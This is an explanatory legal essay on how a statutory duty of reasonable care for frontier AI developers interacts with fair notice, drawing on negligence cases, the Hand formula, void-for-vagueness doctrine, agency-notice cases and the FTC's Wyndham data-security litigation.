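# Fair notice and the duty of reasonable care for frontier AI developers

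## What is a duty of reasonable care, and why does advance notice matter?

A duty of reasonable care is a legal obligation to be as careful as a reasonable person or firm would be in the same circumstances, given the risk and the cost of reducing it. Drivers owe this duty to other people on the road, and surgeons owe it to their patients. A legislature can also place it on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, without listing the safety measures they must adopt. Such a duty does not go out of date when the technology changes, but it makes it harder to provide fair notice, the requirement that people be able to learn what the law demands before they face punishment for breaking it. A developer may not learn what the duty required until a regulator or a court finds that it violated the duty.

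The duty comes from negligence, the branch of private law under which an injured person can sue someone whose carelessness caused the injury.

### Duty, breach, causation and harm

The person who sues (the plaintiff) must prove four things against the person sued (the defendant). The Arizona Supreme Court gave the usual list in *Quiroz v. ALCOA*: a duty to meet a certain standard of care, a breach of that standard, a causal connection between the breach and the injury, and actual harm.

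The 1837 English case *Vaughan v. Menlove* illustrates all four with simple facts. According to the report of the case in Open Casebook's *The Modern Negligence Standard*, a collection for law students, Menlove built a hayrick near the edge of his land, close to two cottages that Vaughan owned. The hay's condition led people to warn him for five weeks that it might catch fire. He was insured and said he would chance it. The rick heated up and caught fire, and the fire spread through Menlove's barn and stables to the cottages, which it destroyed.

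Menlove's lawyers argued that he only had to act honestly and to the best of his own judgement, and that "ordinary prudence" was too uncertain a standard to apply. Chief Justice Tindal replied that a standard based on each person's own judgement would be even vaguer, and that juries had always been able to decide whether a man had been as careful as a prudent man would be. This answers only half of the objection, because a jury's ability to judge after a fire whether a man was careful doesn't mean that he could have judged it beforehand. Menlove was badly placed to make that point, since he had been warned for five weeks.

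Judges decide whether a duty exists, as a question of law, and the details differ between US states. Iowa's courts used to weigh the relationship between the parties, the foreseeability of the harm and public policy, until the state changed its approach drastically in 2009 (Smith, 2023). A case can end at this first element. In *Quiroz*, two lower courts ruled for the defendant on the ground that it owed the plaintiff no duty. A statute that places a duty of care on AI developers leaves them little room to argue that they owe none. If the statute lets a regulator act before an accident, it can also remove the need to show causation and harm. The remaining element is breach, on which notice depends.

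The test for breach is external. Oliver Wendell Holmes, the future US Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1881 that the question was whether the jury thought the defendant's conduct prudent, whatever the defendant had thought. For skilled work, the standard is that of a reasonable professional, as in the example in VCU Pressbooks' *Negligence Torts*. A developer's sincere belief that it had tested a model enough would therefore not be a defence on its own. Holmes did not think this unfair. In theory, he wrote, people are liable only when they fail to use the foresight they have, so a prudent person runs no risk of liability. This answers the worry about notice where the danger is easy to foresee, as with a smouldering haystack.

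### Weighing a precaution against the harm it prevents

The American Law Institute, a private body that restates US case law in systematic form, names three main factors for deciding how much care is reasonable. They are the likelihood of harm, its severity, and the burden of precautions that would "eliminate or reduce" the risk (reproduced in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*). The best-known statement of the same idea is in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, about a barge that sank in New York Harbor.

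In January 1944, two men from a tug badly adjusted the mooring lines of the barge *Anna C*. Six barges drifted off together, and a tanker's propeller broke a hole in the *Anna C*. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because her attendant, the bargee, had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier. The barge's owner wanted full compensation from the companies behind the tug, and the court had to decide whether the owner had itself been careless in leaving her unattended.

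Judge Learned Hand went through thirteen earlier decisions, the oldest from 1843, and found no general rule about absent bargees. His own court had once found fault with a boat whose bargee went ashore for breakfast. It had also excused a barge whose bargee was away on his own business from nine in the morning until half past one. Hand thought no general rule was possible, because the owner's duty depended on three things that varied with the place and the time: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who leaves out a precaution is liable if

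B < P × L

or, in words, if the precaution costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Hand put no figures on any of the three, and his ruling was narrow. In a crowded wartime harbour it was fair to require a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless he had an excuse. Whether one had to be there at night he left open.

To illustrate the test, suppose a developer could add a safeguard for $2 million, and that without it there is a 1% chance of an accident costing other people $500 million. The expected loss is 1% of $500 million, or $5 million. If the safeguard cuts the chance to 0.4%, the expected loss falls to $2 million. The safeguard would prevent $3 million of expected harm for $2 million, so leaving it out is negligent.

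Now suppose the safeguard works less well and cuts the chance by only 0.1 percentage points, to 0.9%. It then prevents $500,000 of expected harm but still costs $2 million, so a reasonable firm may leave it out. The safeguard breaks even at a reduction of 0.4 percentage points, because 0.4% of $500 million is $2 million.

(Hand's formula, read literally, sets the cost of the precaution against the whole of the expected loss, as though the precaution removed the risk entirely. On that reading the developer is negligent in both versions. For a safeguard that only lowers the risk, the sensible comparison is with the amount by which it lowers it, and the Institute's words "eliminate or reduce" leave room for that.)

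A developer can know the legal test perfectly and still not know what it requires, because the answer also depends on whether the safeguard cuts the risk by 0.6 percentage points or 0.1. For a rare accident with a new technology, the developer may have no way of finding out. Counting accidents to distinguish a 1% rate from a 0.9% rate would take, on the usual statistical conventions, roughly 150,000 comparable trials with the safeguard and as many without it. The size of the loss matters too. If the accident would cost $3 billion rather than $500 million, even a 0.1-point reduction prevents $3 million of expected harm, and the developer must buy the safeguard. A barge owner who sees barges break loose over a working life can roughly estimate P, but developers have no such record for an accident that has never happened.

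### Why following the industry is not enough

A firm that cannot do the calculation may follow its competitors' practice instead. Courts treat industry custom as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof. The leading authority is another of Hand's opinions, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which Open Casebook also reprints.

In March 1928 two tugs, each towing three coal barges from Virginia towards New York, passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather. A gale rose the next day, and each tug lost its last barge. The weather bureau at Arlington broadcast reports twice a day. Four other tows had put in at the Breakwater, partly because of the morning report, and the evening report was worse. The two tugs heard neither report because their owner had supplied no radio receivers and the masters' private sets were out of order.

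Most of its competitors had not done so either, since only one line equipped its tugs with receivers. Hand still held the tugs liable. He reasoned that a whole trade might have been too slow to take up a useful new device, and that "Courts must in the end say what is required". Where some operators had thought the device necessary, the court could say that they were right and the rest too slack. One careful firm may therefore be enough to show that the others took too little care, at least when the device is cheap, reliable and plainly useful, as Hand thought a receiver was. He based his view of the price on what a set cost "now", in 1932, four years after the storm.

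Custom still matters a good deal. Hand acknowledged that reasonable prudence is in most cases common prudence, and fifteen years later, in the barge case, the Second Circuit accepted that harbour custom might determine whether a bargee had to stay aboard overnight. A firm that takes fewer precautions than its rivals has reason to worry. Matching their precautions is usually safe, but not guaranteed to be.

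### Rules and standards

Congress had already legislated about radio at sea, but the statute gave the tugs' owner no notice that the tugs needed receivers. As Hand described it, the statute required a transmitter so that a ship could call for help. He found that it had no bearing on the case because the tugs had lacked a receiver.

The statute was a rule, which fixes the required conduct in advance. Reasonable care is a standard, which states a general test that a court or regulator applies to the facts later. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Kaplow (1992) distinguished the two in the same way, by whether a law gets its content before or after people act. Someone has to work out how much care is right in either case, and the choice between a rule and a standard affects who does that work. A legislature that writes a rule does it once. Under a standard, each firm has to do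 it for itself, and a court may do it again after something goes wrong. By that reasoning, a rule saves more work in an industry with thousands of similar firms than in one with a handful.

Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed the law is, though people often equate rules with detail and standards with brevity. A rule can be as short as a speed limit, and a court applying a standard can draw very fine distinctions, as the breakfast case shows. For notice, timing matters more than detail, because a detailed judgment helps the next firm but comes too late for the firm that lost the case.

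Standards can also become firmer rules over time. After 1932, a tug owner who read the law reports knew that going without a radio receiver could lead to liability. But this process is unreliable. A century of decisions about absent bargees had produced no rule, because the facts kept changing. Holmes and Benjamin Cardozo, another American judge, disagreed about whether judges should set fixed rules of care at all. Solomon revisits that debate and doubts the conventional view that juries are ideally suited to finding and applying a community's norms. As a compromise, Solomon proposes presumptive rules that courts would take from statutes, regulations, custom and the market. Firms would get more warning, and courts could still decide that a whole trade had been too lax.

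### What a firm stands to lose

How much notice a firm deserves depends on what happens to it after a breach. It deserves the least when it only has to compensate those it harmed. Once Vaughan's cottages had burned, either he or Menlove had to bear the loss, and doubt about what prudence required was no reason to leave it with Vaughan, who had done nothing wrong. The consequence was milder still in the barge case, where the owner of the *Anna C* recovered in full for the hole in her hull but had to bear one third of the loss from her sinking.

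A civil penalty is different because the money goes to the state, so there is no victim's loss to weigh against the unfairness of penalising a firm without warning. The penalty is meant to punish and deter, but it cannot deter conduct that the firm could not have recognised as a breach. The case for clear warning is strongest for criminal punishment, which adds a conviction and perhaps prison. The underlying reason, according to Simons (2024), is that legal norms, unlike ordinary moral ones, must be public, clear and consistent, and must respect the limits of the state's power to coerce. In the United States, a law that gives too little warning may even be unconstitutional under the void-for-vagueness doctrine.

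An order about future conduct is different because the order itself gives notice, provided it is specific enough to obey. If a court or regulator tells a firm to install a safeguard by a given date, the firm faces punishment only if it then disobeys.

A statute can attach all four consequences to the phrase "reasonable care", which may be clear enough for some of them and too vague for others. The type of consequence is only a rough guide to its severity, since a firm would rather pay a $1 million penalty than $500 million in damages.

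### Early enforcement and advance knowledge

Discussions of open-ended duties often confuse whether anyone can apply the standard before harm occurs with whether a firm can know in advance what the standard requires of it.

A regulator can enforce a duty of reasonable care before anyone is harmed, if the legislature allows it. An ordinary negligence suit has to wait for an injury, because harm is one of the four elements. Hand's test doesn't require an injury, because probability, gravity and burden are all estimates about the future, and a regulator can make them before a barge sinks. If an inspector had boarded one of the tugs in 1927, found no working receiver and fined the owner, that would have been enforcement before harm. But the owner would have learned of the requirement only from the fine, since no statute or earlier decision had required tugs to carry receivers.

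A legislature could publish an exact list of safeguards but leave enforcement to injured people, who can sue only after an accident. Firms would then know their duties from the first day, before anyone could enforce them. Giving a regulator early powers does not by itself solve the problem of notice, because firms need to know their duties when they choose their safeguards, and even an early inspection usually comes after that.

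Many legislators prefer an open-ended duty for fast-changing technology, even though they know that a list of required precautions would give better notice. To write a good list, they would have to find out which precautions are worth their cost and hope that the answer held until someone amended the statute. As Hand read it, for example, the radio statute was meant for distress calls, and a ship could carry the required set and still sail into a gale without a forecast. A duty of reasonable care covered receivers as soon as they were cheap and reliable, without an amendment. It also leaves firms to work out which precautions are worthwhile, and they usually know more about their own systems than a legislature does.

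## When is a legal standard too vague to enforce?

The US Constitution limits how vague a legislature can be when it punishes people for breaking a duty. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments forbid the federal and state governments to take life, liberty or property without due process of law, and courts treat fair notice as part of due process. Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, courts refuse to enforce a law that is too vague to give fair notice. A duty of reasonable care is likely to survive a vagueness challenge, because the phrase has a long-established legal meaning and courts apply it to what a firm did. A firm is more likely to succeed by arguing that it had no warning of a particular requirement. How much warning it can demand depends partly on whether a court or an agency decides what the law means.

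### Lack of notice and arbitrary enforcement

A law can be too vague to enforce if people cannot tell what it forbids. In *Lanzetta v. New Jersey* (1939), the Supreme Court wrote that nobody should have to guess what a penal statute means when life, liberty or property is at stake.

A law can also be too vague because it lets officials decide whom to punish. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Court considered a California law that, as the state's courts read it, required people who loitered or wandered the streets to give police "credible and reliable" identification on request. Police detained or arrested Edward Lawson under it about fifteen times in less than two years. The Court struck down the law because it let each officer decide what counted as credible. The Court considered this risk of arbitrary enforcement more important than the lack of notice.

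Giving a firm notice doesn't always prevent arbitrary enforcement. Suppose a regulator writes privately to one firm, lists the safeguards it considers reasonable, and then penalises the firm for ignoring the letter. The firm had notice, but nothing in the law stopped the regulator from demanding more of that firm than of its rivals. Published guidance that also binds the regulator would deal with both problems.

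### When "unreasonable" is clear enough

In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected an argument that the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, was too vague to enforce as a criminal law. A jury had convicted five defendants who ran a turpentine and rosin company. The Court had recently read the Act to forbid only "undue" restrictions on competition, and the defendants argued that this was a matter of degree, so a man could go to prison because his honest judgement differed from a jury's. Justice Holmes answered that the law is full of such cases. A driver who kills someone may be guilty of murder, manslaughter or something less, depending on how dangerous his driving was, even if he thought he was being prudent. The Court reversed the convictions for a different reason, which was that the trial judge's instructions allowed the jury to convict on evidence that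 showed only cheating. Federal courts still quote *Nash*, as a district court in Tennessee did in July 2025.

Eight years later, in *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Company* (1921), the Court reached the opposite result. Congress had made it a crime to charge an "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessities, punishable by a fine of up to $5,000, up to two years in prison, or both. Prosecutors charged a St. Louis grocer with selling sugar at about 20 cents a pound. The Court held that the law "forbids no specific or definite act" and said that enforcing it would be like punishing any act against the public interest that a judge and jury thought unreasonable. Judges who had tried hard to apply it had reached conflicting results. The Court struck the law down even though it covered only people who acted "willfully".

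The case could have gone the other way, since juries routinely decide what is reasonable. In *Weeds*, a companion case, a separate opinion argued that a ban on conspiring to charge "excessive" prices was definite enough, because a court could compare the price with fair market value. If the majority had accepted that test for sugar, the grocer would have faced a trial.

The best-known statement of the notice test, from *Connally v. General Construction Company* (1926), is that a law fails if people of ordinary intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning and differ as to its application". The Oklahoma law in that case required firms working for the state to pay at least the "current rate" of daily wages in the "locality". A company building bridges paid some labourers $3.20 a day, and the state's labour commissioner told it that the current rate was $3.60. His own survey of employers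 near Cleveland, Oklahoma, had found rates from $3.00 to $4.05. Each day of underpayment was a separate offence, punishable by a fine of $50 to $500 or three to six months in prison.

The Court found the Oklahoma statute uncertain because it assumed a single current rate when there were many, and because it did not define how far a locality extended. Holmes and Brandeis agreed that the company should win, but for a different reason. They thought the company was not breaking the law by any measure available near Cleveland, where some employers paid only $3.00. Their approach would have protected the company without striking down the statute.

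In *Connally*, the Court also tried to explain why it had upheld some imprecise laws. Some used technical terms that people in the trade understood, and others used words with a settled common-law meaning, even if people could disagree about how to apply it. In the rest, the text or the subject matter supplied "a standard of some sort". The Court admitted that it was sometimes hard to say exactly what separated these laws from those it had struck down.

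Reasonable care fits the common-law category well. Holmes's main example in *Nash* was dangerous driving, which a jury judges by the external test of negligence. But he measured danger by "common experience", and developers have little common experience of rare accidents with new AI systems. They could argue that they are closer to the grocer's position, because their industry has no stable practice to consult.

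The argument that reasonable care is too vague a standard for frontier AI developers has some force, but less than it first seems to. Under Holmes's account of negligence, a firm is not liable for a danger it could not have foreseen, so it doesn't need constitutional protection there. The harder case is one where everyone foresees the danger but experts disagree about the value of a precaution. *Nash v. United States* suggests that the Constitution allows a jury to resolve that disagreement after the event, even in a criminal trial.

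### What intent adds

The Court returned to unreasonable prices in *United States v. National Dairy Products Corp.* (1963). A federal statute made it a crime to sell at "unreasonably low prices for the purpose of destroying competition or eliminating a competitor". Prosecutors alleged that National Dairy had used its size to finance a price war against small dairies around Kansas City, selling milk below cost. A trial judge dismissed these charges, ruling that the statute was too vague, but the Supreme Court sent them back for trial.

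The majority read "unreasonably low" to cover sales below cost with no legitimate commercial reason. A dairy could still sell off milk that was about to spoil, or match a competitor's lawful price. The statute also required a purpose of destroying competitors, which narrowed the crime further, and a firm that sells at a loss for that purpose has less reason to be surprised by a prosecution. The statute in *Cohen Grocery* had required only a wilful act, which did little to narrow the crime because grocers always set their prices deliberately.

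In *National Dairy*, the Court did not decide whether "cost" meant only direct cost or included a share of overheads, because the company might have sold below both. Justice Black and two others dissented. They thought that *Cohen Grocery* should control the case, and that if the statute needed so much reconstruction, Congress should do it. The majority also denied that "a bead-sight indictment can correct a blunderbuss statute", so a precise accusation helps only if the statute had already given enough warning of what it covered.

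This reasoning does little to support a duty of reasonable care, because negligence normally requires no bad purpose. A legislature could require knowledge, for example by penalising only developers that knew of a serious risk and failed to act. This would give developers clearer notice, but careless firms that had never looked for the risk would escape penalties.

### Why businesses get less protection

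The modern list of factors comes from *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982). An Illinois village required shops to hold a licence if they sold items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs", and set fines of $10 to $500. Flipside, a shop that sold pipes and rolling papers among other things, challenged the ordinance before the village had enforced it. The Supreme Court upheld the ordinance and explained that the Constitution demands different amounts of clarity from different laws:

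- Economic regulation needs less precision, because its subject is often narrow and businesses can be expected to check the law before they act.
- A business may be able to ask the regulator what a rule means, or use an administrative process to find out.
- Courts tolerate more vagueness when the penalty is civil rather than criminal, because a mistake costs less.
- A requirement that the offender acted knowingly can make up for some vagueness, especially where the complaint is about notice.
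- A law that threatens constitutional rights such as free speech needs more precision. The Court thought this was perhaps the most important factor.

The Court gave the factors no weights, so they indicate how strict a court will be but don't determine the result. Most of them favour a duty of care for large AI companies, which can afford lawyers and would usually face civil penalties. Whether a company can ask what the duty requires before it acts depends on how the legislature designs the scheme. If the only enforcer is an attorney general who brings lawsuits and gives no advice, the company may have nobody to ask.

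Courts give closer scrutiny to vague laws that might discourage protected expression, according to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia. A company that thinks a duty of care restricts what its model can tell users therefore has a reason to present its vagueness challenge as a speech case. That argument is much weaker against a duty to protect a model from theft.

Using the same words for civil and criminal liability also causes difficulty. In *Zenith Radio Corp. v. Matsushita Elec. Ind. Co., Ltd* (1975), a federal district court in Pennsylvania considered a civil claim under the Antidumping Act of 1916, which also made the conduct a crime. The judge left open whether the same words could be clear enough for civil liability but too vague for a conviction. A legislature can avoid this problem by defining the criminal offence more narrowly.

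### Attacking the whole law or one penalty

A firm can argue that a law is invalid for everyone (a facial challenge) or only that the law gave the firm too little warning about its own conduct (an as-applied challenge). A successful facial challenge stops enforcement of the provision altogether, while a successful as-applied challenge may cancel only one penalty.

Under *Hoffman Estates*, a facial vagueness challenge to a law that does not threaten constitutionally protected conduct succeeds only if the challenger shows that the law is impermissibly vague in all of its applications. A firm whose conduct the law clearly covers therefore cannot challenge it as vague because it might be unclear when applied to others.

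Suppose a statute requires developers to take reasonable care against theft of their models. A developer that left its most capable model on a public server without a password would lose both a facial and an as-applied vagueness challenge, because any sensible reading of the duty prohibits that. A developer that encrypted the model but let forty employees copy it would have a better as-applied argument, particularly if its rivals did the same and the regulator had published nothing about employee access. But uncertainty about whether forty employees is too many would not make the statute unenforceable against the first developer.

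A company that sues before anyone has enforced a law, as the AI developer xAI did over Colorado's AI law in *xAI v. Weiser*, has no penalty to contest, so it usually has to challenge the law more broadly. The court then has to imagine how officials will apply the law. Courts are reluctant to do this, and the usual reason, given in *National Dairy*, is that they should not declare an Act of Congress unconstitutional based on hypothetical cases when a later court could read it more narrowly.

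### What *Johnson* and *Dimaya* changed

Two more recent decisions made facial challenges somewhat easier without threatening ordinary standards of care. The law in *Johnson v. United States* (2015) raised the sentence for illegal gun possession from at most ten years to at least fifteen if the offender had three earlier convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offences. One clause defined violent felonies to include any crime that "involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another".

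Judges had to apply the clause in an unusual way, although its words look no vaguer than "reasonable care". Under the Court's earlier decisions, they ignored what the offender had done, imagined an ordinary case of the crime, and estimated how risky that was. For witness tampering, a judge had to decide whether the typical offender offers a bribe or threatens violence. After trying to make the clause workable in four earlier cases, the Court held it void in *Johnson*.

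The government had argued that some crimes clearly fell within the clause. The Court replied that a vague law can be void even if it clearly covers some conduct. It pointed out that the law in *Cohen Grocery* was void, even though a grocer who charged a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would surely have charged an unreasonable price. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the "all of its applications" test in *Hoffman Estates*.

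The Court also wrote that it did not doubt the constitutionality, in general, of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real-world conduct, and it quoted Holmes's passage from *Nash* about matters of degree. *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) concerned a law under which the government could deport a non-citizen for a "crime of violence", a term that covered felonies that by their nature involved a substantial risk of physical force. The Court found this provision void too, because judges again had to imagine an ordinary case of the crime.

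A typical duty of reasonable care avoids the vagueness problem in *Johnson*, because a court examines the tests a developer actually ran and the safeguards it used. A statute could still be open to challenge if it made liability depend on the risk posed by an imagined "ordinary" model of some class. The Court in *Johnson* objected to the combination of an imagined case and an uncertain threshold of risk, so a statute with only one of the two would be easier to defend.

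Lower courts have not read the two decisions as broad permission to strike down laws. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), a case about the US no-fly list, the Ninth Circuit kept the general rule that people whose conduct a law clearly covers cannot bring a facial vagueness challenge, though it said there might be exceptions.

The five justices in the *Dimaya* majority also disagreed about civil penalties. Four applied the strict test used for criminal laws because deportation is so severe. Justice Gorsuch, the fifth, doubted that civil laws in general deserve more lenient treatment, since many now impose heavier penalties than some criminal statutes. If a majority of the Court adopted his view, a large civil fine for failing to take reasonable care would need a clearer legal standard than *Hoffman Estates* suggests.

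### Notice of what an agency wants

A separate line of cases concerns penalties imposed by regulators. Even if a regulation is valid and the agency's reading of it is permissible, a penalty can be unfair if the firm had no way of knowing about that reading. In that case, courts usually cancel the penalty but leave the regulation in force.

*General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a D.C. Circuit decision, is an example. General Electric flushed old electrical transformers with a solvent to remove PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals, then distilled the dirty solvent so that it could reuse most of it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) read its regulations to require the company to burn the solvent without distilling it first, and fined the company $25,000. The court deferred to the EPA's reading but cancelled the fine, because the regulations were unclear and parts of the EPA had disagreed about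 what they meant.

The court asked whether a firm acting in good faith could identify the agency's requirements with "ascertainable certainty" from the regulations and the agency's other public statements. This test requires clearer notice than the ordinary vagueness test because a court that defers to an agency may accept a reading that is merely permissible, so a firm could study the rule carefully, reach a better reading and still be in breach. The D.C. Circuit later used the same principle against a vehicle recall order in *United States v. Chrysler* (1998).

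The agency can give notice without writing a new regulation, either by publishing guidance or by warning a firm directly and giving it time to comply. This makes the test easier to satisfy than the word "certainty" suggests. A firm that continues after a clear warning will struggle to argue that it lacked notice, though it can still argue that the agency is wrong about the law.

In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) indecency findings against Fox and ABC because neither network had fair notice of the FCC's stricter policy when it broadcast the programmes. The FCC had announced in 2004 that a single "fleeting" swear word could make a broadcast indecent, then applied its stricter approach to programmes the networks had already shown. These included an ABC drama with about seven seconds of nudity, for which the FCC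 fined ABC and its affiliates nearly $1.24 million.

The Court gave Fox relief even though Fox had paid no fine, because the FCC could count the violation when setting a later penalty and a finding of indecency could damage a broadcaster's reputation. A regulator therefore cannot avoid the notice requirement by declaring a breach and waiving the fine, at least where the declaration has consequences like these.

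In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012), decided three days earlier, the Court refused to defer to the Department of Labor's reading of the law because doing so would have unfairly surprised drug companies. For decades, the Department had not objected when the companies paid their sales representatives no overtime. In 2009 it began to argue in court briefs that the law required overtime pay. Deferring to that reading would have exposed the companies to very large bills for past conduct. The Court instead interpreted the law itself and ruled for SmithKline. If the Court's own reading had matched the Department's, the lack of warning would not necessarily have protected the company.

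### After *Loper Bright*

Until 2024, federal courts often had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that requirement. Judges must now decide for themselves what a federal statute means, though they may consider the agency's view.

This helps firms, since an agency can no longer win simply because its reading of a statute is reasonable. But it may also weaken their argument about notice. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a data security case, the Third Circuit reasoned that firms are owed ascertainable certainty only where a court defers to an agency. Where the court interprets the statute itself, a firm is entitled only to notice that its conduct could fall within the statute. On that reasoning, *Loper Bright* moves many disputes about federal statutes from the stricter test to the looser one.

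This inference has limits. *Loper Bright* was not about penalties or notice, and *Fox* did not make fair notice depend on deference. Courts can also still defer to an agency's reading of its own unclear regulations if the conditions in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) are met, and the stricter test keeps its original purpose in those cases. If Congress enacted a duty of reasonable care and an agency then wrote detailed but unclear regulations under it, a firm could have a stronger fair-notice claim than if the agency had written none.

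*Loper Bright* recognised that Congress sometimes gives an agency discretion, and that words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable" can do so. If "reasonable" does so here, a court would decide how far the discretion extends and leave choices within those limits largely to the agency. If the agency first announces such a choice in an enforcement case, the reasons behind the ascertainable-certainty test seem to apply again. But a court could equally treat "reasonable care" as a familiar common-law phrase that judges can interpret on their own.

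*Loper Bright* interpreted the federal Administrative Procedure Act, so it does not govern how state courts read state statutes. States have their own rules about deference, but the constitutional requirement of fair notice still applies to state laws.

### A test for any reasonableness duty

1. **Do the words have an established meaning in the law or the trade?** *Connally* treats this as a strong reason to uphold a law, and reasonable care has such a meaning. Courts could still disagree about how much that helps where an industry has no settled practice.

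2. **Does the law judge what the firm did?** *Johnson* and *Dimaya* both accept standards applied to real conduct. They leave open how much imagined conduct a law can use before it becomes too vague.

3. **How severe is the penalty, and must the firm have known it was doing wrong?** Criminal penalties require more clarity, and a requirement of knowledge or bad purpose usually helps. Whether very large civil penalties should get the lenient treatment in *Hoffman Estates* is disputed.

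4. **Could this firm have recognised the breach before it acted?** The relevant evidence includes the statute, earlier decisions, published guidance and any direct warning. A firm whose conduct was clearly careless will normally lose, even if the duty is unclear at the margins. After *Johnson*, the exceptions to that rule are uncertain.

5. **Who decided what the duty required?** If a court read the statute itself, *Wyndham* supports the looser test. If the court deferred to an agency's reading of its own regulation, *General Electric* supports ascertainable certainty. It is unsettled which test applies when Congress has left the meaning of "reasonable" to an agency.

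## How have courts judged "reasonable" data security?

Courts in the United States and Australia have allowed regulators to sue companies for unreasonable data security without first publishing a list of required measures, at least when the company's security was plainly poor. But one US appeals court refused to enforce an order that told a company to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme, because the order did not make clear what the programme had to include.

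The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, brought the two leading American cases. In 2005 it started bringing cases against companies that had failed to protect customers' data from hackers. Most of the companies settled, so judges have had few chances to decide what reasonable security is.

### The test for an unfair practice

The FTC brings these cases under section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and doesn't mention data security. Congress chose broad words on purpose. Judge Ambro recounted in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015) that a Senate committee considered listing unfair practices in the original Act of 1914, but gave up because businesses could always invent new ones.

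This freedom later got the FTC into trouble. In 1978 it tried to ban all advertising to children as unfair. Congress responded by refusing to fund the agency, which shut for several days, according to Judge Tjoflat (2018), in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*. In 1980 the FTC wrote to two senators to explain how it would use the power in future, and in 1994 Congress turned the core of that letter into law as 15 U.S.C. 45(n). The FTC may now call a practice unfair only if:

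- the practice causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves; and
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

The words "is likely to" let the FTC act before anyone is hurt. The last condition requires a comparison much like Judge Hand's in the barge case.

### Three break-ins at Wyndham

The hotel company Wyndham Worldwide licensed its name to about 90 independently owned hotels. Each hotel's computer system held guests' names, addresses and payment card details, and Wyndham connected these systems to its own network.

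In April 2008 hackers broke into the local network of a hotel in Phoenix. They then guessed user names and passwords until they got into an administrator's account on Wyndham's network. They took unencrypted information from more than 500,000 accounts and sent it to an internet domain in Russia.

Hackers broke in again in March 2009 and took the card details of about 50,000 people from 39 hotels. Wyndham didn't notice for two months, until customers complained about fraudulent charges. It then found malware from the earlier attack on the systems of more than thirty hotels. Late in 2009 the hackers broke in once more and took details of about 69,000 customers from 28 hotels. Wyndham found out in January 2010, after a credit card company received complaints. In all, the FTC counted more than 619,000 affected customers and at least $10.6 million in fraud.

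The FTC sued in June 2012. It alleged a series of failures which, "taken together", had exposed customers' data unreasonably:

- Wyndham let hotels store payment card details in readable text.
- At least one hotel's system accepted "micros", the name of the software's developer, as both user ID and password for remote access.
- Wyndham put no firewalls between the hotels' systems, its own network and the internet.
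- It knowingly let a hotel connect a computer whose operating system had gone more than three years without a security update.
- It kept no adequate inventory of the computers on its network, so it could not trace the source of at least one attack.
- It did not adequately restrict outside vendors' access.
- It lacked reasonable means of detecting intruders, and after the first attack it did not watch for the same malware.

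Wyndham asked the courts to dismiss the case before trial. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed to decide whether the FTC could treat poor cybersecurity as an unfair practice and whether Wyndham had received fair notice. Judges must assume the allegations are true at that stage, so nobody had yet tested the FTC's account with evidence.

Wyndham argued that the FTC lacked the power to sue it, because a business does not treat its customers unfairly when criminals attack the business itself. Ambro disagreed, because a company can be liable for harm that it should have foreseen even if a criminal directly caused it. He thought the second and third attacks would be especially hard to call unforeseeable. Wyndham also warned that the FTC might next sue supermarkets that were sloppy about sweeping up banana peels. Ambro replied that a supermarket where 619,000 customers had slipped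 would hardly deserve immunity.

### What Wyndham was entitled to know

Wyndham argued that it lacked fair notice because the FTC had never told hotels which security measures they needed. It claimed a right to know the FTC's view with "ascertainable certainty", the demanding test that the D.C. Circuit had used to cancel General Electric's fine. The Third Circuit held that this test did not apply, mainly because of what Wyndham had said elsewhere in the case.

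By the court's count, Wyndham had argued seven times that courts owed no deference to any FTC rule or decision on cybersecurity. If that was right, the judges would have to interpret the statute themselves, and the FTC's interpretation would not bind Wyndham. The company was therefore entitled to notice of what the statute meant, but not to separate notice of how the FTC interpreted it.

Suppose instead that the FTC had formally ruled that hotels must change administrators' passwords every month, and that courts had to accept any reasonable ruling. A hotel that changed them every two months could fairly complain that it had no way to predict the monthly requirement. Ambro added that an agency's readings of the law are harder to predict than a court's. A company's lawyers can apply a court's methods, but an agency may change its reading when a new president takes office.

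Wyndham had fair notice as long as it could foresee that a court could find its conduct unfair. The court set this low bar by applying the *Hoffman Estates* factors to a civil statute that regulates business. The cost-benefit test in section 45(n) was "far from precise", but companies could see from it that they had to weigh the probability and size of the harm to consumers at a given level of security against the cost to consumers of a higher one. Some cases would be close, but the Constitution did not entitle companies to a standard precise enough to prevent that.

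The word "could" makes this protection weak. After a serious breach, even a fairly careful company might admit that a court could rule against it, without knowing how much more security the law required. The Third Circuit did not have to address that problem because Wyndham never argued that its practices passed a reasonable version of the cost-benefit test. The FTC had also accused Wyndham of using no firewall at all at critical points and no encryption for certain customer files, rather than weak versions of either.

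### The repeated attacks, the guide and the earlier complaints

The history of break-ins counted heavily against Wyndham. Ambro wrote that, at least after the second, it should have been "painfully clear" to the company that a court could find its security inadequate. The break-ins are weaker evidence of what Wyndham should have known in April 2008, before the first attack. For that period the court relied on how basic the missing precautions were and on what the FTC had already published.

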